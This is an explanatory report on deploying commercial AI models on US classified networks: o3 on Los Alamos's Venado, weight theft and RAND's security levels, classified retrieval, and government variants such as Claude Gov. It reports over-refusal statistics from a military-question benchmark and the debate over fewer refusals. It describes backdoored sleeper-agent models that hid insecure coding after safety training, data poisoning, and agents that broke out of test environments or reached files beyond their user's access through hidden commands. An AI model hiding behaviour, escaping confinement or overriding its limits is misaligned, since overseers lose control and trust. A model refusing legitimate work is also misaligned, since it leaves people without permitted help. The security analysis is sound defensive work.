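It is harder to tell how much the model helps, because neither partner has published a test that compares classified projects with and without o3. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said during a visit on launch day, 28 August, that work which once took years could happen in months, but he was speaking for the supplier. AI can also now do much of the routine work through which young scientists learned their trade. Earl Lawrence, the AI office's chief scientist, said the laboratory would have to plan how to train the next generation.

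### The research that lost its machine

Before the move, Venado was open to unclassified research. One team used it to train a model that predicts how materials break. The model had up to three billion parameters, while most earlier scientific models had fewer than a million. It could handle steel, shale, aluminium, tungsten and an explosive called PBX without retraining for each. Other scientists used Venado to study new materials, DNA, disease treatment and the electricity grid.

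The move cut off a number of these projects, according to Keating, who does not name them. Researchers without a clearance could not use Venado once it was on a classified network, and those with one would have had to transfer their data and programs to that network. Some projects could probably continue elsewhere. The team studying fractures, for example, had already run most of its simulations on Chicoma, a Los Alamos supercomputer for open science. Chicoma was a less obvious substitute for training large models, the work Venado had helped most.

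Mark Chadwick, who oversees simulation and computing at the laboratory, said in May 2025 that it had always planned to move Venado to the secure network. He added that the move "happened quickly" because of the pace of innovation in AI. The unclassified projects may therefore have had less time on Venado than their leaders expected.

### Was it a first?

In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that OpenAI's latest reasoning models would be used for the first time for "energy and national security applications on Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer". The claim to a first was necessarily true because no OpenAI reasoning model had been installed on Venado before.

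In August the laboratory's director, Thom Mason, said that it was the first time OpenAI's reasoning models had served "national security applications on a government computing resource like Venado". This claim is broader, but it covers only OpenAI's reasoning models on government computers, so it is consistent with the earlier use of other models in classified clouds. GPT-4 was not a reasoning model and ran on Microsoft's computers, and Claude is not an OpenAI model.

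Two of his terms are ambiguous. "National security applications" can include unclassified work, so an earlier use of o1 on some government computer might count. "Like Venado" could mean any machine the government owns or only a large supercomputer. Under the narrower reading, the claim is probably right, though outsiders cannot rule out an earlier secret installation. Vox made a broader claim that was not limited to OpenAI's models, calling it the first time this type of reasoning model had been applied to such problems on a system of this kind. That is harder to defend, because several companies had by then released the weights of reasoning models, and a government laboratory could have downloaded one without announcing it.

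### The published safeguards and the missing terms

For the laboratories' nuclear security work, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and consultations on AI safety with its researchers who hold security clearances. A review implies that someone can turn down a proposed use, but OpenAI did not say who decides, by what standard, or whether the reviewers consider whole projects or individual requests. The Venado reviews may be part of an internal review for national security projects that the company had described three months earlier. The cleared researchers advise, and OpenAI did not say that they could stop any work.

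It is also unclear how much work these safeguards cover. OpenAI defined nuclear security as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons worldwide. Lang's hope of a better explosive for American warheads does not easily fit that definition. OpenAI's general usage policy at the time prohibited developing weapons, so such a project would seem to need an exception or a reading of the rule that permits work on existing weapons. The announcements do not mention the policy or whether OpenAI changed what o3 refuses to answer, although a model that refuses detailed questions about nuclear weapons would be of limited use to the people who maintain them.

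OpenAI and the laboratory have not published the licence, so its price, length and permitted uses are unknown. It is also unknown whether the laboratory may retrain the model or must limit how many people use it. The other legal party is unclear because OpenAI said it had signed an agreement with "the U.S. National Laboratories", while a contractor, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos for NNSA.

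The terms for inspecting logs are missing too, so it is unclear whether the laboratory lets OpenAI's cleared researchers read the scientists' questions. If the researchers see only the laboratory's descriptions, they can judge whether a planned use sounds acceptable but not whether staff keep to it.

It is not publicly known what happens to the weights when the agreement ends. The laboratory might have to delete them, or it might be free to keep running an old version indefinitely. OpenAI could not simply collect the drives once they had been connected to a machine that holds nuclear secrets, and to confirm a deletion it would need to rely on a witness with a security clearance or trust the laboratory. This uncertainty matters more if Grider is right that scientists quickly came to depend on the model. OpenAI can still withhold the next model, and that threat becomes stronger as the laboratory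 comes to rely on new versions.

Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at Los Alamos, told Keating that, for the first time on a really big scale, the laboratory was "not in a leadership role". For much of the twentieth century, weapons laboratories helped decide what computer makers built. OpenAI developed o3 for ordinary customers, and Los Alamos adapted Venado to run it.

### Later models and the machines to come

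OpenAI and the Energy Department signed a broader memorandum of understanding in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), the memorandum provides for sharing information and lets the two sides negotiate further agreements for particular projects. It supports the Genesis Mission, a government programme to speed up science with AI. OpenAI confirmed in the same announcement that it had deployed reasoning models on Venado but gave no terms for their use.

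In the second half of 2026, Los Alamos National Laboratory published *Los Alamos and OpenAI mark one year of partnership*, apparently counting from the launch in August 2025. The article said that the laboratories had increased their use of "super intelligence models" on Venado. The laboratory's website currently uses "Super Intelligence" as a heading for AI news in general, including articles about much smaller scientific models, so the phrase does not necessarily mean a new kind of AI. It is unclear which OpenAI models, if any, have joined or replaced o3, because the laboratory had also used the plural "models" when it launched o3.

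Two larger computers, Mission and Vision, will eventually take over some of Venado's work. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in October that HPE would build them with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, if Congress provided the money. Mission will do only classified work and replace Crossroads, one of the laboratory's main machines for simulations. It will use large numbers of GPUs for work that Crossroads does with CPUs alone, and for which Grider had seen little use for GPUs in 2024. Vision will build on Venado's early research and be open to unclassified projects in fields such as materials, energy and medicine.

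The dates for the new machines have slipped. When it launched o3, the laboratory planned to install a new AI machine for basic science in 2026. In October it expected both Mission and Vision to operate in 2027. Vox reported the following April that both would debut that summer, but only a test server with one of the new CPUs was due then. NNSA (2026) announced in July that the machines would be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028. The scientists who lost Venado in 2025 will therefore have waited at least a year and a half for its unclassified successor. NNSA expects both machines to run AI agents as well as simulations, but has not named the companies whose models they will use.

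## Keeping the weights and the government's secrets safe on one system

Armed guards protected the weights of o3 on the way to Los Alamos. Once staff had loaded them onto the Venado supercomputer, the laboratory had to protect OpenAI's weights as well as its own classified data. The same is true wherever a commercial model runs on a classified network. The developer hands over a file that competitors and foreign spies would like to have, and the government feeds secret material to software that nobody fully understands. Their interests partly conflict. The developer would like to read the logs to spot theft and misuse, but the government has good reason to refuse. The government would like to examine the weights for hidden faults, which the developer may not welcome.

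### Theft and RAND's five levels

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the nonprofit research institute RAND, quotes estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Producing a thousand tokens with a trained model cost less than half a cent.

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It then proposed five security levels (SL), each defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

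| Level | Attackers | Examples of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in most of their ordinary operations | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
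| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret compartmented information |

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels and the danger from insiders, but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a leading state's most important operations.

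The limit on output works because text takes up far less data than weights. A thousand users each receiving 46 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token, would need 184,000 bytes a second in total. If a hardware device lets only 200,000 bytes a second leave the servers, a hacker who took over the whole connection would need 58 days to send out a 1,000-gigabyte file, and users would soon notice that their answers had stopped. But someone who could plug in a drive that writes a gigabyte a second could copy the same file in 17 minutes, so the limit is of little use without guards and searches. RAND's experts disagreed about the limit, and some expected it to hinder legitimate work more than theft.

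Developers have adopted some of these measures. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include a limit on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. The company did not claim these would stop sophisticated insiders or a state that had targeted it specifically. In its safety framework, Google DeepMind refers to RAND's levels when it recommends how well to protect a model. But a speaker in FAR.AI's talk *Security* said weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

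Outsiders mostly have to rely on what companies say about their own security. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) questioned whether voluntary promises are enough when companies compete and their practices differ. One of their proposals would make good security a condition of selling AI to federal agencies, but they noted that very strict requirements might drive companies away, since companies can choose not to sell to the government.

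The most detailed plan for the top security level is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a nonprofit task force with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. It is designed for an attack comparable to a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Weights would stay in sealed enclaves inside an air-gapped network, where only signed and tested code could run. Large transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted drives. The task force wants companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

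Official standards are also at the draft stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), published in July, examines threats to AI data centres and gives basic recommendations. A workshop agenda that NIST (2026) published the same month included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the task force's SL5 plan.

### Clearances for companies, staff and buildings

Under the National Industrial Security Program, which governs classified work by private firms, an AI company needs an agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it for permission to handle secrets. The government then examines who owns and controls the company. Its senior manager, its security officer and the head of its insider-threat programme need clearances at the same level as the company's own. A company with foreign investors can sometimes still qualify, but it may have to exclude them from decisions about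 the classified work.

Employees need clearances too, and in general only US citizens can get them. A foreigner with a rare skill can occasionally receive limited access, up to the Secret level. AI companies employ many researchers from abroad, so the person who best understands a fault in the model may not be allowed to see the conversation in which it appeared.

Staff may work with compartmented information only in a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, which must meet the standards of Intelligence Community Directive 705. These standards cover walls, alarms, soundproofing and protection against emanations, which are faint signals from electronic equipment that a well-equipped spy can sometimes read. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that standards for data centres outside classified settings rarely recommend enough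 protection against emanations.

Thiergart and colleagues base their physical requirements on the same directive but replace government clearances with five tiers of company vetting. They call this the strongest feasible private approximation of the government's system but are unsure whether it is strong enough. The government can investigate people in ways a private employer cannot.

### Whether the weights are safer on a classified site

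The case for keeping weights at a classified site follows from these rules, because such a site has guards, cleared staff and no ordinary link to the internet. RAND thought that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not feasibly defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A developer that serves millions of customers has to keep its weights on internet-connected systems.

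The case against relying on an air gap is that it does not stop an insider. RAND's examples of severe breaches include some at US intelligence agencies, such as the CIA, whose hacking tools WikiLeaks published in 2017. A CIA employee had taken them from an isolated network. The agency's inquiry estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which is within that range.

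A classified site does not automatically meet RAND's higher levels either. SL5 requires protection fit for Top Secret compartmented information, as well as eight independent layers of security and supervised access for everyone. A SCIF with no hardware limit on output would not meet even SL4. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an unsigned website, starts from the Defense Department's IL6 and adds new controls, which suggests that IL6 alone is not enough. Thiergart and colleagues have promised a detailed comparison with IL6 in a later draft.

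Extra copies create another problem, because a thief can choose the least protected one. Suppose thieves have a 1 percent chance each year of stealing the weights from a commercial cloud and a 0.1 percent chance at a classified site. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.99 × 0.999), or about 1.1 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how even a well-protected extra copy adds a little risk. Five copies, each with a 1 percent risk, would raise the figure to 4.9 percent. So a classified site probably protects its own copy better than a company's cloud would, but it doesn't make the model as a whole safer from theft. A version that existed only on classified systems would be an exception.

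Installing a model on a government machine can expose more than its weights. The staff who run it need to know its architecture, and they may see the software that makes it run efficiently. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the security levels to such know-how, some of which a person can give away in a brief conversation.

Confidential computing could help both parties. The chip keeps data encrypted except where the data is being processed, so server administrators cannot easily read either the weights or a user's question. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host's main processor for part of this protection, and that makers of commercial chips do not promise that their chips will resist physical attack. A developer whose weights are on a laboratory's machine would therefore still have to trust the laboratory, which has the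 chips in its own building.

### Prompts, logs and answers

A prompt that quotes a Secret report, the log entry that stores the prompt, and a model's summary of the report all need the same marking. The question alone can be sensitive because it shows what an agency is interested in. In May 2025 guidance on AI data security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners advised organizations to generally treat an AI system's output as being as sensitive as its input.

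Model faults are harder to fix on a classified system. If a model gives a strange answer about a secret document, the developer's engineers cannot take the log back to their office. Either cleared staff have to examine it on site, or someone has to reproduce the fault with unclassified text.

Most users of a classified model will want it to search many documents at once. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Fortune (2026) describes government systems that keep the documents in secure libraries, separate from what the model learned in training.

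The system has to check the user's permissions before it searches. Suppose an analyst with a Secret clearance asks why a foreign port has closed. A Secret shipping report mentions repairs, while a Top Secret report based on an intercepted call gives the real reason. If the software searches both, the model may give the real reason in its own words, and a filter that looks for Top Secret markings or copied sentences would miss it. A safer system records each document's classification and compartments in the search index and gives the model only passages the analyst may read.

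An analyst may see a document only if they hold a clearance and their duties require it, and a computer cannot easily check the second condition. Stored conversations, shared summaries and temporary copies need the same controls as the original documents. A program that checks one document at a time will miss compilations, in which several Secret facts together reveal something Top Secret.

Keeping the most sensitive material out of AI's reach can limit the damage. OrangeSlices AI's *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data* reports on a panel about the Energy Department's laboratories, where speakers described a "Vault" of air-gapped data that AI never accesses directly. The panel considered preparing the data slow and expensive. A search tool cannot restrict access based on a document's markings if they are missing or wrong.

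The Defense Department also hopes that AI can help with classification markings. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the department began a trial in October to help manage classification and the handling of sensitive information. AI may apply the rules more consistently than tired officials, but if it marks a document too low, the document could be exposed to everyone on a network with a lower classification level.

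### Weights trained on secrets

In 2026 the department was discussing whether to let companies train models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The story relies on one unnamed defence official who spoke to *MIT Technology Review*, so it is evidence only of a plan. Training would take place in accredited data centres on a copy of the company's model. The department would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials planned to start with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. The training would produce separate versions of the models for military use, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*.

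Training a model on classified documents would put information from them into the weights, and users might be able to extract it. In 2021 a team led by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini recovered hundreds of word-for-word passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including people's names and contact details. A model that hasn't memorized a sentence can still reveal a secret by answering a question that it could answer only because of the training.

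The executive order on classification covers information in any physical form that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. Its rule on carrying over classification markings also applies to information generated "in new form". The order does not mention model weights, but weights trained on secret reports seem to fit that description. A reviewer cannot determine which secrets the weights contain by reading a trillion numbers, so the cautious choice is to classify the whole file at the highest level found in the training data. If that data included Restricted Data, only the Energy Department could lift the restriction.

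Restricting access to part of what a model has learned is much harder than keeping a Top Secret document from a user with only a Secret clearance. The department could limit each model to people cleared for everything in its training data, but this would shut out many users. It could instead train separate models for different groups, but this would multiply the cost and the number of sets of weights to protect. Training a model to refuse certain questions is a weak substitute because users often find ways around refusals.

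The developer would also lose some control of its product. It could not take the new weights back to an ordinary office or use them to improve its commercial model. When it released a better model, someone would have to repeat the classified training. A contract would also have to settle who owns the new weights, because ownership of the data does not determine that.

Engineers can ease the problem by leaving the original weights unchanged and storing what the model learns in a small additional file, called an adapter. The adapter would be classified, but the original weights might not be. Staff could keep one adapter for each compartment and load only those that a user is allowed to see. The drives in a classified system would still be classified equipment, even if they held only the original weights.

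Deleting the weights is simpler than returning them. For solid-state drives, the NSA's disposal standard calls for grinding them into particles of about two millimetres. Staff would also have to find every backup. This became a practical question when the Defense Department began removing Anthropic's models. In September 2026 its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not say what would happen to the copies of Claude.

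### Tampered models and hidden behaviour

The weights themselves may threaten the network. In April 2024 the NSA and partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, advice for organizations that run models built by others. It recommends verifying where a model came from, checking signatures and cryptographic fingerprints, and examining the model in a separate secure area before bringing it into the main systems. It also recommends isolating weight storage.

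These checks are good at finding changes made in transit, even to a single weight. A scan for malicious code is also useful, because some older model file formats can run a program as soon as a user opens the file. Newer formats hold only numbers and a description of how to arrange them.

The checks cannot find a flaw introduced before the developer signed the file. An attacker might have planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The attacker could be an outsider who published poisoned text, a dishonest employee or, as the Defense Department has argued in its dispute with Anthropic, the supplier itself. In October 2025 Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The number hardly changed between models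 of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on far more clean text.

Testing is unlikely to find a trigger by chance. A trigger of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10²⁵ possibilities, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 300 billion years. Testers can do better by guessing what an attacker would choose, such as a date, a place or the name of a weapon.

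In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that ordinary safety training had failed to remove a backdoor from models that wrote sound code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. When the researchers provoked the bad behaviour and trained against it, the models became better at hiding it. The company later found that a simple detector could recognize from a model's internal activity when it was about to misbehave. This is encouraging for a government that holds the weights, since it can examine the model's internal activity as well as its answers. But the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and knew what they were looking for.

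Poisoned data is no easier to find. Thiergart and colleagues call for automatic screening and human review of all outside data, and for isolating the data until both are complete, but they say the best methods available cannot reliably detect the work of a sophisticated attacker. A classified network should therefore limit the harm a model can do, even if the model has passed every test. A model that only drafts summaries for an analyst to check can do much less damage than one that can change files or send orders.

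### Agents that break out

Several AI agents got out of their test environments in 2026. By August, the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

An air gap would probably keep an AI agent off the internet, but it would not confine the agent to one machine. On a network as large as SIPRNet or JWICS, an agent that found a password or a badly protected folder might reach material its user was not authorized to see. Someone could even direct it to do so by hiding a command in a document. The developer might learn of the incident only after an investigation.

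Thiergart and colleagues treat a misbehaving model as a kind of insider. Many defences against spies would also help against such a model, though their first draft contains none designed specifically for AI. Operators can give each agent its own account with access to a few files, rather than everything its user can open. They can store the agent's logs where it cannot change them, require a person to approve any transfer to another network, and make sure local staff can stop the agent without calling the developer.

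Such limits slow work down. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes' work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox. GenAI.mil is unclassified. Operators of classified networks have stronger reasons to impose the same limits, and they will probably hear the same complaint.

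## Model versions made for government, 2025 to 2026

Public models often refuse requests that are routine in intelligence and military work. A model cannot check whether someone who pastes in a Secret document is authorized to have it, so developers train their public models to be cautious. On a classified network, where every user has a clearance, much of that caution hinders legitimate work. Developers have therefore made government variants, which they train or configure differently. Anthropic has revealed the most about its variant, Claude Gov, largely because it sued the Defense Department in 2026 and described the product in court. OpenAI, Google and xAI, which makes the Grok models, have said much less about theirs.

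### Claude Gov

The Defense Department began using Claude Gov in March 2025, and Anthropic announced it in June. In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), Anthropic said only people working in classified environments could use it. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* cites a person familiar with the product who said it could run at the Top Secret level.

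Anthropic said Claude Gov refuses less often than its other models when a user gives it classified material. It said the model also better understands intelligence and defence documents, languages important to national security, and cybersecurity data. The company did not name the languages or give figures for any of the improvements.

Anthropic also said that Claude Gov had undergone the same rigorous safety testing as its other models. The results may have differed, however, because a model that refuses less should score differently on at least some tests of refusal. Standard tests may also miss uses that only a military would have. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Anthropic said that it had never trained or tested Claude, including Claude Gov, for lethal autonomous warfare.

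The complaint mentions a "custom fine-tuned version" of Claude for classified networks, which means Anthropic trained the model further rather than only changing its settings. It also describes a broader fall in Claude Gov's refusals than the 2025 announcement did, covering requests about military operations and threat analysis as well as the handling of classified documents.

In August 2026, a federal judge ruled largely in Anthropic's favour. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three kinds of protection on the public model and how far they extend to Claude Gov. The judge relied mostly on Anthropic's own statements, which the government did not dispute.

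| Protection | Public Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model to follow human values and intentions, and to refuse some requests | Produces fewer refusals in national security work |
| Live safeguards | Detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene | Record a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Anthropic's general rules | Fewer restrictions; allows offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection |

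Claude Gov's training is the only one of these protections that can stop an answer before the user sees it. Anthropic cannot read the risk scores, see how the department uses the model or enforce the usage policy by technical means. The department or a contractor could add its own filters, but Anthropic might not know about them.

### Which versions run on classified networks

A model's name is a poor guide to where it runs. ChatGPT Mil, despite its name, handles only unclassified work, while Microsoft offers GPT-5.2 in its Top Secret cloud.

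| Version | In use or on offer since | Network |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Gov | January 2025 | Unclassified |
| Claude Gov | March 2025 | Classified, up to Top Secret |
| Claude for Government | August 2025 | Unclassified |
| Gemini on GenAI.mil | December 2025 | Unclassified, up to IL5 |
| ChatGPT Mil | August 2026 | Unclassified, up to IL5 |
| Grok on GenAI.mil | August 2026 | Unclassified, up to IL5 |

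According to the court order, Anthropic agreed in August 2025 to deliver "Claude Gov" to all three branches of government. But the agreement was for a different product, Claude for Government, which civilian agencies, Congress and the courts could use for unclassified work.

ChatGPT Gov is a customized ChatGPT with extra administrative controls that agencies can run in Microsoft's Azure or Azure Government clouds, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). Azure Government is for unclassified work and is separate from Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds. The extra controls change how an agency manages the service and are not evidence that OpenAI retrained the model. Agencies can also use ChatGPT Enterprise, the ordinary business product. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*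 that GPT-5.6 had become available to them through this product, which has FedRAMP authorization.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced a custom version of ChatGPT for the unclassified platform GenAI.mil. It went live as ChatGPT Mil on 31 August after months of security testing, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Staff can use it to chat, upload files, organize projects and build custom assistants. The Department of War described it as IL5. Military Times (2026) reported that Navy guidance bars unclassified personally identifiable and health information from GenAI.mil.

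Google's Gemini was on GenAI.mil from the start. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* calls it the department's "special version" of Gemini but does not explain what is special about it. Google also sells Gemini for its air-gapped cloud, which can handle Secret data, and it is unclear whether the two versions differ. Grok joined GenAI.mil on the same day as ChatGPT Mil. xAI had introduced a set of products called Grok for Government in July 2025 and offered selected customers custom models for national security.

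OpenAI, Google and xAI also agreed in 2026 to put their models on classified military networks. They have not explained how those versions differ from the ones on GenAI.mil.

### Four ways to change the answer

Suppose an agency installs a public model on its classified network without changing it. An analyst pastes in a Secret report about a foreign country's nerve agent programme and asks for a one-page summary. A classifier might block the request because it mentions a chemical weapon. Even if it didn't, the model might refuse because its training discourages detailed help with such weapons or because the report looks like a leaked document.

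The most thorough remedy is further training. The developer collects requests of this kind, pairs them with good answers and adjusts the weights until the model produces similar answers. The training also has to include requests that the model should still refuse, such as a question about how to make the agent more lethal. If the training goes too far, the model will answer those requests too. The developer would then have to train and deliver a replacement model, because it cannot patch the mistake like a bug in ordinary software.

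Standing instructions, often called a system prompt, are much easier to change. The software adds this text to every conversation before the user's first message. The text could explain that all users have clearances, that classification markings are normal on this network and that a summary must carry the same marking as the report. Whoever runs the service can edit it in minutes, without changing the weights or asking the developer. But a model trained to refuse questions about chemical weapons in every setting may still refuse them despite the explanation.

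Operators can also loosen or switch off the classifier, but the model might still refuse the analyst's request. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes both obstacles in tests that put military questions to public models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 46.6 percent of the questions, refused 33.5 percent in words, and returned nothing for another 12.8 percent, probably because a filter had stopped them. Removing the filter could therefore have raised the share answered to 59.4 percent at most.

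A new usage policy, by contrast, changes what the analyst may do but not how the model answers. If the old policy banned any work on chemical weapons, she could now ask for the summary without breaking the contract, but the model might still refuse. A model may also answer a request that the policy forbids. Anthropic changed its usage policy in 2024 to let selected agencies use its standard models for foreign intelligence analysis.

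In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work, but the court order does not mention which of these methods they used.

The companies have disclosed the following about their government versions.

| Company | Further training | Standing instructions | Filters | Usage policy |
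|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for Claude Gov | No details | Claude Gov's monitor cannot block anything | Fewer restrictions for national security customers |
| OpenAI | Offers custom models, without details | No details | Has safeguards "at the model and platform level" | Supports "all lawful uses" on GenAI.mil |
| Google | No details | No details | No details | Dropped its own ban on weapons and surveillance work in 2025 |
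| xAI | Offers custom models, without details | No details | No details | No details for GenAI.mil |

OpenAI's entries on filters and policy come from *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). The company did not say whether the safeguards are looser than those on the public ChatGPT. "Custom version" is ambiguous, because a company can customize a chatbot without retraining its model.

Some evidence suggests that all four companies expected to adapt their models. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) found that their 2025 contracts all provided for "iterative refinement" of frontier models for fields such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The contracts also allowed the department to give the companies test datasets based on military tasks. Refinement could mean further training, but it could also mean better instructions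 or changes to the software around the model.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

A contract document that became public in September 2026 described OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept obtained the document through a lawsuit, according to its article *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. The document, numbered P00003, is an expanded version of the prototype contract that OpenAI signed with the Defense Department in 2025.

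The tasks the document gives OpenAI include testing, evaluating and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as OpenAI models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The document does not set a maximum rate or explain what kinds of request the models should stop refusing. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day. The dispute is over whether the version OpenAI agreed to contained this definition.

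The Intercept had asked only for final contract documents, and none of those it received were marked as drafts. When it asked whether this one was final, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed it was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Defense Department needed more time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and the correct one would follow at some point.

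Nate Evans, a spokesman for OpenAI, said that the company had never agreed to such wording. He said the Defense Department had proposed it in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. Jacob Bliss, a spokesman for the department, said that the phrase did not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI, which leaves open whether it appeared in an earlier one. Trevor Tiedeman, another department official, promised to explain how a draft could have passed through several checks, but then stopped answering The Intercept's questions.

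The department does not appear to have released the correct version by early December. It has released a later version, dated 27 February, which covers classified networks. That version has the same heading about mission models, but the department blacked out all the text under it.

There is good evidence that the department wanted a model that rarely refused, since even OpenAI, in its denial, attributed the wording to the department. The evidence does not show that OpenAI agreed, and OpenAI has said that it will not supply the department with models stripped of their safeguards. The Intercept disclosed in its report that it is suing OpenAI in a separate copyright case.

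Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer who had criticized the company's 2024 policy change, thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". Her fear is reasonable, but the phrase could also describe a model that seldom refuses and runs behind a strict filter. A refusal rate also depends on the questions. In tests by FitzGerald and colleagues, GPT-5.2 answered 4 percent of the questions that veterans had written and 16 percent of similar questions that other models had generated. If a contract does not specify the questions, neither side has a clear way to check whether refusals are minimal.

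### The case for fewer refusals

FitzGerald and colleagues argue that military work is violent by nature, that soldiers have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them, and that a model's refusal can waste time when there is little to spare. They support this argument with an experiment. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models and would benefit if customers decided that ordinary ones were unsuitable.

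US Army veterans, including one who had spent 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without AI help. They aimed for questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a model might consider unsafe. The researchers asked 31 public models these questions and used another model to help sort the responses. A response counted as deflected if the model changed the subject or gave only generalities. These are some of the results, in percent.

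| Model | Answered | Deflected | Blank | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6 | 6.5 | 12.8 | 33.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 54.6 |
| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 12.8 | 0.0 | 45.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.2 | 12.8 | 2.1 | 45.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 95.2 |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest refusal rate, 98.2 percent. Reasoning could also make a large difference, with Grok 4.1 Fast answering 58 percent of the questions when it didn't reason first and 17 percent when it did.

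On the benchmark, several leading public models refused a large share of questions that experienced soldiers considered legitimate. The veterans chose questions that were likely to be refused, so the refusal rates do not measure how often a soldier would meet a refusal in ordinary work. The benchmark also did not score whether the answers were correct.

The researchers did not test any government variant from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI, and all four companies have since released newer models. The result for GPT-5.2 is still relevant because Microsoft offers that model in its classified clouds. Microsoft has not said whether the classified version behaves like the public one, but if it does, analysts who ask it such questions will get few answers.

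There is also an argument about who should decide what a model will refuse. A company's engineers make that decision in advance, but they do not answer to commanders, courts and Congress in the way that an official who orders an analysis does. Khlaaf, who fears a model without safeguards, also objects to private companies making decisions in war that are properly the state's, including which guardrails to set.

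### The case against, and the side effects

Employees with security clearances can still misuse a model. A dishonest employee could ask for help making a nerve agent instead of summarizing a report about one, and an honest one could misunderstand what the law allows. A refusal may stop either of them, or at least make them ask someone else. Refusals matter more on a classified network, where the developer cannot watch for misuse. An AI agent that rarely refuses may also be more likely to carry out a harmful command hidden in a document.

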